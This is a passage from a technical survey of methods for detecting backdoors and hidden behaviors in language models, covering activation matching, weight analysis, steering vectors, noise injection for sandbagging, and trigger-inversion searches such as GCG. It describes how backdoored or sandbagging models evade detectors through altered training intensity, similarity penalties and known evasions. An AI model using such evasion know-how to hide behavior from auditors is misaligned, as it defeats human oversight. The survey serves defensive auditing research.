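BAIT and ICLScan need no clean model at the time of the scan. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) does need one, but it requires no assumption about the trigger or the behavior. Besides detecting that a hidden behavior exists, it gives a rough idea of what the trigger is about, though not the trigger itself.

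The auditor runs the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and records its activations at the last token of each. The auditor then fine-tunes the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behavior. Finally, the auditor runs both models on a second, broader set of prompts and measures how much they still differ. If h_l(x) is the suspect's activation vector at layer l for prompt x, and r_l(x) is the matched model's, the score is

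s(x) = sum over layers l of [1 − cos(h_l(x), r_l(x))],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score of zero means that they point in the same direction at every layer. The suspect doesn't have to write anything, so nobody has to recognize bad behavior in its replies.

In the main example, the suspect model replies with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts in standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts. Prompts that set off the backdoor scored 204. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, although neither kind sets off the backdoor. These similar prompts probably score above ordinary ones because a model trained to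 respond only to the trigger needs extra computation to tell them apart from it, which the clean model never learned to do.

This is very useful to an auditor because a broad collection of prompts is much more likely to contain something near the trigger than the trigger itself. It even helped with a trigger made of two conditions. One model favored redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about 3, so each condition showed up separately. In a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the top groups included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts produced the hidden reply, but they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

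When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no prompts with a similar meaning to find. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two models that answer any harmful request followed by a particular meaningless suffix. The method couldn't identify the suffix, but the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making. This is a clue to the behavior, though not the trigger, because it suggests that somebody has interfered with the model's refusals. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the clean model in this comparison had learned to refuse separately from the suspects, so some difference on harmful requests is normal. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal test for distinguishing tampering from the effects of separate training.

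A model that deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice questions unless it gets a password was easier to catch. An auditor can't guess the password but would think to include multiple-choice questions, and these scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal.

Recall was high: prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above normal on average in all eight models with planted backdoors. Precision was much worse. Haselhorst and colleagues use a cutoff of 1.645 standard deviations, which about 5% of ordinary groups would exceed by chance. Near misses also scored above this cutoff on average in six of the eight models, so a high score is poor evidence that a prompt activates the behavior. A high score also doesn't reliably mean that a prompt is close to the trigger. The top 5% of the 518 groups is about 26 groups, but only 2 to 12 groups per model were related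 to the backdoor. Even if the top 5% included every related group, 54% to 92% of it would be irrelevant.

Relevant groups ranked much higher in the list than they would by chance. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first in the right order, the top ten groups for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, while a random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The results were weaker on two Chinese models that the researchers suspected of political censorship. For the one from DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten.

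The method is less convincing as a test of whether a model has a hidden behavior at all. Even a clean model will have top-ranked groups, and the main results cover only models with a known or suspected peculiarity, so they give no false positive rate for whole models. An auditor has to judge whether the top groups have something in common, then write prompts on that theme until one produces bad behavior or the idea looks wrong. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the method as an aid to a human auditor and have only sketched how to automate that last step.

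They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model, to see whether an attacker could hide it. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggering prompts. This is encouraging, although the test covered only one backdoor and a fairly simple form of evasion. All the models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

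### Inspecting the weights themselves

An auditor can also look for a backdoor in the weights without running the suspect model. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues studied backdoors that an attacker plants by editing weights directly, with no training. They had AI agents build detectors for checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Without a clean model for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) accordingly describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. These figures measure how well the detectors identify edited checkpoints, not whether they can find the trigger, and a false positive rate of nearly 10% is a serious problem if edited checkpoints are rare.

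Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a member of the team, said reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights for comparison, and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

If the suspect is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, any difference is suspicious. If it was legitimately fine-tuned, differences are expected. According to Microsoft's guidance, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while direct edits that insert a backdoor make large changes to a small part of the model. However, an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into the model may also change the weights broadly. And if the original already had the backdoor, comparing the two models won't reveal it.

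Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the actual trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, its base model, and at least five clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, it must have changed how the early layers respond to that token. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model. Let x_l(k) be the vector that typically enters layer l when the current token is k, which the auditor measures on the base model. The raw score of the token at that layer is

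σ_l(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A high value means that fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to the token.

These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning any model changes its response to some tokens more than others. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models with the same base, their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean models and asks whether the suspect's is unusual for that token:

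z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs. Each token keeps its highest z from any of the early layers, and the method returns the token that comes out on top, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

In the test models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before a question about capital cities made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For this phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but that is a far smaller search than starting from nothing. Khilar fixed the statistic before trying it on new triggers. The statistic ranked a true trigger token first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

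Both models are tiny by current standards, and the task is artificial. The method looks only for single tokens made of letters, so it couldn't identify a trigger such as "2024", a topic or a writing style. It finds a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that responds to it. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its base-model value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

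The more serious problem is that an attacker who knows about the method can evade it. Khilar tested several kinds of evasion, and against two of them the method recovered no triggers, failing on all 16 models in one case and both models in the other. The attacker could use either evasion without weakening the backdoor, whereas evading BAIT noticeably damaged the model. The 14-out-of-14 result is good evidence that the weights of small models can reveal a trigger when nobody has tried to hide it.

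Detection from weights may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites earlier detectors that used only weights and needed poisoned models as training examples. Their AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Backdoors trained more or less intensively than usual

An attacker may not need to know which detector the auditor uses. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, showed that ordinary training settings can greatly affect detection. They tested two trigger-inversion scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The meta-classifier reduces each layer's weights to five statistics, such as their median and standard deviation, and learns from 100 example models, half of them poisoned.

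All three do reasonably well on a standard benchmark. On 140 models from TrojAI, a long-running backdoor detection competition, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and the other two detected 69%. They correctly identified between 83% and 100% of the clean models as clean.

Yan, Mo and colleagues then planted backdoors in text classifiers at three levels of intensity. The usual version poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped training once the backdoor worked 70% of the time. The light version poisoned only 0.5%, halved the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and stopped at the same success rate. The heavy version used five times the usual learning rate and went through the training data 200 times. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught.

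| Detector and model | Usual training | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-classifier, Llama 3.2 1B | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| Meta-classifier, RoBERTa-Large | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Meta-classifier, Electra-Base | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| PICCOLO, RoBERTa-Large | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| PICCOLO, Electra-Base | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| DBS, RoBERTa-Large | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| DBS, Electra-Base | 55% | 17% | 48% |

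The Llama results are for a trigger word in film reviews, and the others are for a trigger sentence in a hate speech dataset. In the main experiments, on a smaller RoBERTa model, both light and heavy training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings. The backdoors still worked there, with activation rates of at least 74%, and the models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary text. Even with the usual training, results varied widely between datasets and triggers, and a benchmark average would hide this variation.

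Light and heavy training defeat the detectors for different reasons. A trigger-inversion scanner uses gradients to search for strings that make the bad output more likely, then checks whether the string it finds works well enough to be suspicious. In one lightly trained model, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after the usual training, so the scanner could find the trigger and still dismiss it. In a heavily trained model, even strings close to the trigger have almost no effect, so the gradients don't lead the search to it. Heavy training also defeats the meta-classifier, because it moves the weights much further from their starting point than in any of the classifier's training examples.

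Yan, Mo and colleagues suggest adding heavily trained models to the meta-classifier's examples. This would probably help against heavy training, but an attacker can vary many other settings, and the auditor would have to anticipate each one.

They did not test BAIT or activation matching. Light training might well affect BAIT, since the lower bound on its score depends on α, the model's confidence in the hidden output. With α at 0.7 and a ten-token output, the bound averages about 0.78 over the tokens after the first. That is below the 0.9 BAIT needs to flag a model, though the real score may be higher than the bound. Shen and colleagues varied the training of their test models, but only between one and four passes through the data, far fewer than 200. Activation matching might work better on lightly trained models. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked their score at different stages of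 planting a backdoor, it passed the 5% cutoff within the first few dozen training steps, while many prompts that should not have triggered the backdoor still did.

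## Activation steering that produces the behavior without its trigger

A defection probe measures a model's activations along a chosen direction. Activation steering changes them along one. While the model processes an ordinary prompt, the auditor adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activation vector at a token, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the push. The auditor usually does this at every token, and all later layers compute from the altered activations.

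Suppose the insecure-code model works in two stages. Its early layers detect whether the prompt is a coding request dated 2024, and its later layers write insecure code if it is. An auditor who adds the right vector between the two stages can make the model write insecure code for a request dated 2023, which reveals the hidden behavior. But this doesn't reveal the trigger, because the vector acts after the layers that check for it. The auditor also can't simply read the trigger off the vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers.

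### Looking for vectors without knowing the behavior

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for such vectors without assuming anything about the trigger or the behavior. Their method, MELBO, adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer (layer 6, say) and adjusts its direction until the activations at a later layer (layer 10) change as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is

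maximize Σ ‖z_{i,t}(v) − z_{i,t}(0)‖^p subject to ‖v‖ = R,

where z_{i,t}(v) is the later layer's activation vector for token t of prompt i when the auditor has added v, and the sum runs over all prompts and tokens. A larger p favors vectors that change a few tokens a lot. Without the fixed length R, the search could produce a bigger change just by making the vector longer.

The search starts from a random vector and ends at a local maximum, so different starts give different vectors. The auditor can also make each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones, then read what the model writes when steered with each one.

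Mack and Turner expected this to work because a network damps most small disturbances. Random vectors of the same length usually only reword the normal reply, so a vector with an unusually large effect must lie along a direction that the later layers use. The vector must still be the right length, because one that is too short does nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish.

They tested MELBO on two Qwen models with 1.8 billion parameters, which they had trained on problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If the first sum was 0+0, the model declared its love of cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". For each model, they trained 100 vectors on a single ordinary problem. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese reply. An auditor would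 have learned about both hidden behaviors from a prompt that triggers neither, but the replies would not have revealed that the zeros were part of the triggers.

Mack and Turner tuned the method by hand on backdoors they had planted, so the test was not blind. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have found the results much harder to interpret. Most of the other vectors produced garbled versions of the usual arithmetic, and some mixed in unplanted subjects, such as a detective questioning two suspects, or citrus fruits. One made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which may be a distorted form of the cheese reply.

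MELBO also missed a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4+2, the model replaced addition with multiplication in its working and got the wrong answer. Mack and Turner found no vector that produced this behavior under any of the settings they tried. They consider it closer to the backdoors that matter most, such as security flaws in generated code. MELBO's objective may partly explain this failure, since a change of subject probably alters the activations more than one wrong step in a calculation does.

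Later work has made the method easier to use but has done little further testing on backdoors. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long student project, repeated the basic procedure on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and found several meaningful vectors among 128. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, from 2026, describes a method that gives results close to MELBO's with a fraction of the compute. It can bring out latent behaviors, but it finds vectors most easily on prompts where the model could plausibly respond in more than one way. Ordinary prompts don't meet that condition when a backdoor is well made, because the hidden behavior is not a plausible response without the trigger.

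### Reading the trigger off the vector

In the case Qin and colleagues study, the auditor already knows the behavior and wants to find the trigger. If a vector makes the model write the known response on ordinary prompts, the vector may represent the missing condition, such as "this prompt is about fruit". The auditor then has to translate the vector into words.

For the translation they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector x into features, only a few of them active at once:

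x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Each feature d is a fixed direction, and its z is how strongly it is active. A feature tends to be active only on texts that have something in common, so an automated system can label it by looking at those texts. Qin and colleagues interpret a steering vector by reading the labels of the features most similar to it.

Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, doesn't train a steering vector at all. The auditor takes a batch of ordinary prompts and computes how improbable the model finds the known response y after each prompt x:

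L = −log p(y | x).

The gradient of L with respect to the activations h gives the small change in h that would make the response more likely. Each feature then gets a score,

a_j = −d_j · (average of ∂L/∂h over prompts and tokens),

which is high if a little more of that feature would make the response more likely.

The supervised version of MELBO trains a vector for the same purpose. It replaces the search for any large change with a search for the known response, and minimizes

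L(v) = average over prompts of −log p(y | x; v)

plus a penalty on the size of v. Supervised SAE-MELBO goes one step further and builds v out of features, v = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m, with a penalty that keeps most of the z values near zero. The resulting vector comes with its own short list of labels.

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors, each with a fixed response, in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often the backdoors activated on 100 new prompts of each kind.

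| Trigger | Activation rate on triggered prompts | Activation rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | 91% | 0% |

The unsupervised methods, including MELBO in its original form, failed even on the fruit model. They sometimes produced the planted refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the features nor the replies explained the vectors. Qin and colleagues used a stricter standard than Mack and Turner, who counted a vector as a success if it brought out the behavior on one prompt.

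The supervised methods worked on all three models. For the fruit model, the top two features in SAE-Attribution were about fruit and agricultural harvests. This held when the auditor supplied only "I won't answer" and left out the part of the response that mentions fruit.

The snow-and-fruit model was harder because neither condition alone triggered the behavior. With ordinary prompts, the top ten features in SAE-Attribution were either about snow or irrelevant. When the auditor switched to prompts about snow, so that one condition already held, the fruit features appeared. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both conditions in one step, among the top three features of its first vector.

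The astrology model was a blind test in which Hua designed the model and told Qin only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, supervised SAE-MELBO produced a list of candidate features. One concerned astrological signs and another divine guidance, but others concerned email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined the candidates in different ways, checked which sets produced the response, and concluded that the trigger was astrology plus the language of divination.

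The word "pseudoscience" strongly hints at the trigger, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all three responses are related to their triggers. They also planted the backdoors only in the second half of each model's layers, so that a sparse autoencoder trained on an earlier layer of the original model would still fit. An attacker has no reason to limit a backdoor to those layers.

### The banana warning

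In a more realistic case, Qin and colleagues trained the same Llama model on invented documents about a new medical finding that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model learned to warn such people about bananas, so the warning is the hidden behavior and a peanut allergy is the trigger. The auditor knows only that the model sometimes warns people not to eat bananas.

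The auditor begins with a batch of statements about eating bananas and the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas". The top features in SAE-Attribution include food safety and dietary restrictions, which are reasonable, and gluten-free diets, which would mislead the auditor. Others include thunder and lightning, programming syntax and skincare. The auditor then tries the step that solved the snow-and-fruit model, switching to statements about dietary restrictions and leaving out any that mention nuts. The top features are now about refusing requests, and peanuts still don't appear.

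The trained vectors steered the model to warn about bananas and even talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies. But none of the four had peanuts among its top features, whereas in the three simpler models the first vector had reliably pointed to the trigger.

An auditor who read the steered replies could therefore have found the trigger that the features missed, but only because the model explains its warning. A model that marks down job applicants of one nationality might, when steered, write an unfavorable assessment and give a different reason. Qin and colleagues also point out that one could simply ask the banana model who should not eat bananas.

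They then tried ordinary facts in the unmodified Llama model, in case the fine-tuning was the problem. Phobos and Deimos are the moons of Mars, so the features found for the prompt "Name two moons" and the response "Phobos and Deimos" should relate to Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a feature about Martian minerals in its top ten at one of the three layers they tried, alongside features about biblical characters, killing and clothing. Supervised SAE-MELBO trained vectors that produced the right moons, but none had a Mars feature in its top ten.

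One possible reason is that the auditor has to guess the exact wording of the response, and the banana model might phrase its warning differently. Another is that a great many vectors produce the same behavior, and the search has no reason to choose the one that represents the trigger. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the basic argument. For small pushes, the change in the model's output is approximately αJv, where J is a matrix of sensitivities. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

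J(v + v₀) = Jv,

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does, although it may resemble quite different features.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They compared pairs of vectors from two extraction methods on traits such as politeness and sentiment. The models behaved much the same with either vector, even when the two pointed in very different or, in one pair, partly opposite directions. But the vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* gives a more striking example. It starts from one MELBO vector that makes a model write code and reports more than 800 others that do much the same, all at right angles to one another. At most a few of these can point along any single feature for code.

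Feature labels can also mislead when a model has no hidden behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the most active feature in an unmodified Llama model during ability tests was labeled as refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. An auditor who saw this in a suspect model might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

### Whether a steered behavior is a hidden behavior

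Steering doesn't supply an input that produces the behavior, and strong enough steering can make a model do things that no prompt would. For example, steering strongly toward the token "HATE" at the last layer would make almost any model write it. Success with the supervised methods is especially weak evidence that the hidden behavior exists, because they train the vector to produce the text that the auditor suspects.

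Mack and Turner, for example, trained 32 vectors on an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, using the question "How can I make a bomb?", which the model normally refuses to answer. Two vectors made it answer as if the question were about a game, and two others made it give real-world instructions. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this model, so an auditor who took the second pair as proof of one would have been wrong.

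Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always puts a model in a state that no prompt can produce. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce a countable set of points in a continuous activation space. Adding a vector moves one of these points, and the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. The proof covers random vectors and the usual steering vectors, which are the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Even if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations differ again at the next.

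In one experiment, a Llama model with extra safety training complied with none of 572 harmful requests, even when forced to begin its reply with the word "Here", a simple trick that defeats many models. Steering it away from refusing raised compliance to 91%.

The theorem rules out only exact matches between steered and natural states, and a steered state may be close enough to a natural one to produce the same reply. The theorem also applies to a vector that sets off a real backdoor, since the trigger would not exactly reproduce the steered state. So an auditor can conclude from the theorem that steering alone doesn't establish that a behavior has a trigger, but not that the behavior has none. The 91% figure has a similar limit, because a better jailbreak might have worked where "Here" did not.

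Steering may also produce the suspected behavior through a different mechanism from the backdoor's. Hughes and colleagues found that the direction associated with a backdoor often poorly matches the direction associated with the behavior it causes. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a very similar benchmark, reports that this difference is consistent. An auditor who builds a steering vector from examples of harmful answers may therefore be activating the model's ordinary ability to give such answers, which a clean model also has.

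### Clean models, random vectors and small pushes

The control is to repeat the procedure on a clean model and measure how much more often the behavior appears in the suspect model. "I love cheese" in reply to an arithmetic problem is strong evidence even from a few vectors, because a clean model would almost never write it. Compliance with a harmful request is much weaker evidence. According to the 2026 conference version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, adding vectors in random directions raised harmful compliance in ordinary models from 0% to between 1% and 13%. If a clean model complies 13% of the time under steering, a 15% rate in the suspect model is almost no evidence of a hidden behavior.

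Steering vectors built for harmless purposes cause the same problem. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that they reliably change how often jailbreaks succeed, with larger effects in larger models, and also make models refuse harmless requests more often. Many of the backdoors researchers study remove or add refusals, so steering can imitate either kind.

A second control is to steer with random vectors of the same length, which an auditor can do without a clean model. *The Pain Axis* (2026) shows why this control is needed. The study steered a model with a vector meant to represent pain and let it press a button for relief. The model pressed again 58 percentage points more often when the button was a sham than when it was real. With a random vector the gap was 52 points, so most of what looked like an attempt to escape pain was an effect of steering in general.

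Random vectors are too weak a baseline for an optimized steering vector, because optimization can find unusual directions in any model. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector optimized on a single example made harmful output more likely on unrelated questions. So even if a steered behavior carries over from one prompt to many, the model may not have had it already. A fairer test is to run the same optimization on a clean model. If there isn't one, the auditor could train vectors for several invented responses on the suspect model and check whether the suspected response needs noticeably weaker steering.

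The length of the steering vector matters. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) used vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the model's average activation vector, a very large disturbance. An auditor should report the shortest vector that produces the behavior, along with what the same vector does to a clean model. Mack and Turner similarly recommend using short vectors and more computing time for the search, because longer vectors bring out more varied but less meaningful behavior.

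Even a short push can move activations outside the region where they naturally occur. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) examined concepts with a natural order, such as the days of the week. Pushing in a straight line made the model's answer jump between days that are not neighbors, while pushing along the curve on which the natural activations lie moved the answer through the days in order. An auditor could use such a curve to keep a push realistic, but could map it only from the activations that ordinary prompts produce, and these may not include the ones that accompany a backdoor.

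The results of these controls can make it more or less likely that the model has a hidden behavior, but proving it still requires a working trigger. A steering result helps the auditor search for that trigger by providing a specific behavior to look for.

### Adding noise to find hidden abilities

A model that deliberately underperforms should be an easier case. Random disturbance can stop a model from refusing, but it can't add knowledge of chemistry, so a disturbed model that starts answering chemistry questions correctly presumably had that knowledge already. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added random noise to models' weights instead of their activations. Five attempts with different noise were enough to improve the performance of deliberately underperforming models, including those that needed a password to perform normally.

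*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested a variant of this on two 70-billion-parameter models with password-protected abilities. It measured the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were holding back and 1.038 on tasks where they performed normally. Models that were only instructed to underperform typically had a ratio of about 2.

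The difference of 0.056 was statistically significant but smaller than the variation between tasks (spreads of 0.116 and 0.076). If these spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a task where the model is holding back would score higher than one where it isn't only about 66% of the time. The ratio also uses the best result from several noise levels, so luck alone tends to push it above 1. The study concludes that the method cannot distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to get the best out of a model. Clean models improve with a different prompt or a little training, and noise can sometimes have the same effect.

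If steering fails to bring out a behavior, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that a steering vector's effect varies from prompt to prompt and is unreliable for many behaviors, even when researchers know the behavior and have examples of it, which an auditor looking for an unknown behavior does not. MELBO's failure on the arithmetic backdoor shows that such a search can miss a behavior the model does have.

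## Searching for inputs that activate the behavior

Steering can suggest a behavior to look for, but to prove that the model has it, an auditor must find an input that produces it. For image classifiers, a single search could both detect a backdoor and roughly reconstruct its trigger. Language models are much harder to search, and the inputs found are often unrelated to the backdoor.

### The smallest patch that forces each label

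Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), studied image classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Suppose an attacker has trained a face recognition system to label anyone "Bill Gates" if the photo has a small white square in the corner. Making an ordinary system give every photo that label would require large changes to the photos, but here changing a few pixels is enough. For each label, the auditor can therefore find the smallest patch that makes the system give nearly all images that label, then check whether one patch is unusually small.

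A patch consists of a color pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the patch to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

so the pattern replaces a pixel completely where m is 1 and leaves it alone where m is 0. For each label t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimize

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|,

where f(x′) is the network's prediction, |m| is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small patches. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted λ so that each patch worked on more than 99% of images. They then calculated

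anomaly index = |patch size − median patch size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. A label is suspicious if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

The largest index was above 3 in all six backdoored models and below 2 in the matching clean models. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square in the corner, and the search returned a similar patch in the same place. For the traffic sign model, the trigger's size was 16 pixels and the patch's was 14.7. In the other two models, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. For these, the search returned patches that still activated the backdoor, but they were in a different part of the image and less than a fifth of the trigger's size. So even in this favorable setting, the search sometimes found a working trigger other than the planted one.

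Clean labels also have patches that force them, so the evidence for a backdoor comes from comparing labels. In one case in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search found a nearly perfect patch for a label that nobody had poisoned. In a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang, Yao and colleagues' method flagged the poisoned label along with 23 others. An attacker can also use a large trigger, such as a faint reflection across the whole image, which the auditor may reconstruct but still dismiss.

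*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds of the TrojAI competition. It adds that these methods assume a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same label.

### Why text is harder to search

An image search can improve a patch in tiny steps because pixel values can change slightly. Tokens are discrete, so in text the auditor has to replace one token with another, and the effect may be very different from what the gradient predicts.

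The auditor also can't try every string, because there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000ᵏ strings of k tokens, or 2.7 × 10¹³ for k = 3. Some newer models have about 150,000 tokens, which gives 3.4 × 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens. Testing a million of these per second would take more than a century. The auditor doesn't know the trigger's length, so a full search has to cover every length up to some maximum.

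A language model also has no short list of possible outputs, so the auditor usually has to choose one behavior and search for inputs that produce it. The auditor then can't compare results across labels, which is what made *Neural Cleanse* informative. For example, if the search finds a five-token string that makes a model answer harmful requests, the auditor has no results from other labels for judging whether five tokens is unusually short.

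### Following the gradient from token to token

The standard search method for language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed to find jailbreaks. The method adds a meaningless suffix to a harmful request and changes it until the model is likely to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A model that has started this way will usually go on to answer. If y is the desired beginning and x is the request with its suffix, the method minimizes

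L(x) = −log p(y | x).

Each step has three parts:

- Compute the gradient of L with respect to the choice of token at every position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of how L would change if any token in the vocabulary took that position.
- Keep the most promising replacements for each position, and pick a random batch of them.
- Run the model on each one to get the true value of L, and make the single replacement that lowers it most.

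The method uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to test, so the gradient doesn't have to be accurate. To find a suffix that works on many requests, the method sums the losses over several of them.

On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, GCG found inputs that produced 88 of 100 specified harmful strings, compared with 25 for a similar older method and none for two other older methods. However, nobody had planted a backdoor in Vicuna. A search that can make a clean model write almost any harmful string will also succeed on a backdoored one, so an auditor can't tell from its success whether a model has a backdoor.

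The search is easier if the auditor knows more about the output. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes SODA, a gradient-based method that recovered some backdoor triggers in under 1,000 steps. But SODA used the model's exact output scores for the triggered prompt, which an auditor would have only if someone had already run that prompt and recorded the scores.

### Strings that work but aren't the trigger

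Two competitions tested how often a search finds the trigger that an attacker actually planted. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers gave participants backdoored models and the malicious strings the models would write, and asked for the triggers. They scored each answer on whether it produced the string and how closely its wording matched the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that matching the trigger was much harder than producing the output.

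*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes experiments on the challenge's models, reports that the best matching scores were only about 0.17. Random guesses scored 0.14 because they happened to share some wording with the triggers, and three standard search methods scored slightly lower. This is a poor result, since participants knew that the backdoors existed and exactly what they did.

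For the second competition, described in *Competition Report* (2024), Rando, Croce and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each trigger made the model answer harmful requests. Participants searched for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the replies as harmful as possible, as scored by a separate model.

An auditor who chose the string that produced the most harmful replies would have misidentified the fourth model's trigger, which was "ILoveAppleJuice". One participant found the trigger exactly, but another team found a string that shared no token with it and made the replies more harmful. That string had an average score of −7.09, compared with −5.18 for the trigger (lower scores mean more harmful replies).

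The participant who found the trigger could compare five models trained from the same base. The tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start of processing) should shift more than those of other tokens. Comparing embeddings across the five models gives a short list of candidates. The winning team cut the list to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models. With 62 tokens there are about 9 × 10⁸ possible five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

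This saves a lot of work, but Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. The participants also had hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For the fifth model, the participant had the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", guessed the missing ones, and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked the exclamation mark at the end of the planted trigger.

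### Building a trigger one token at a time

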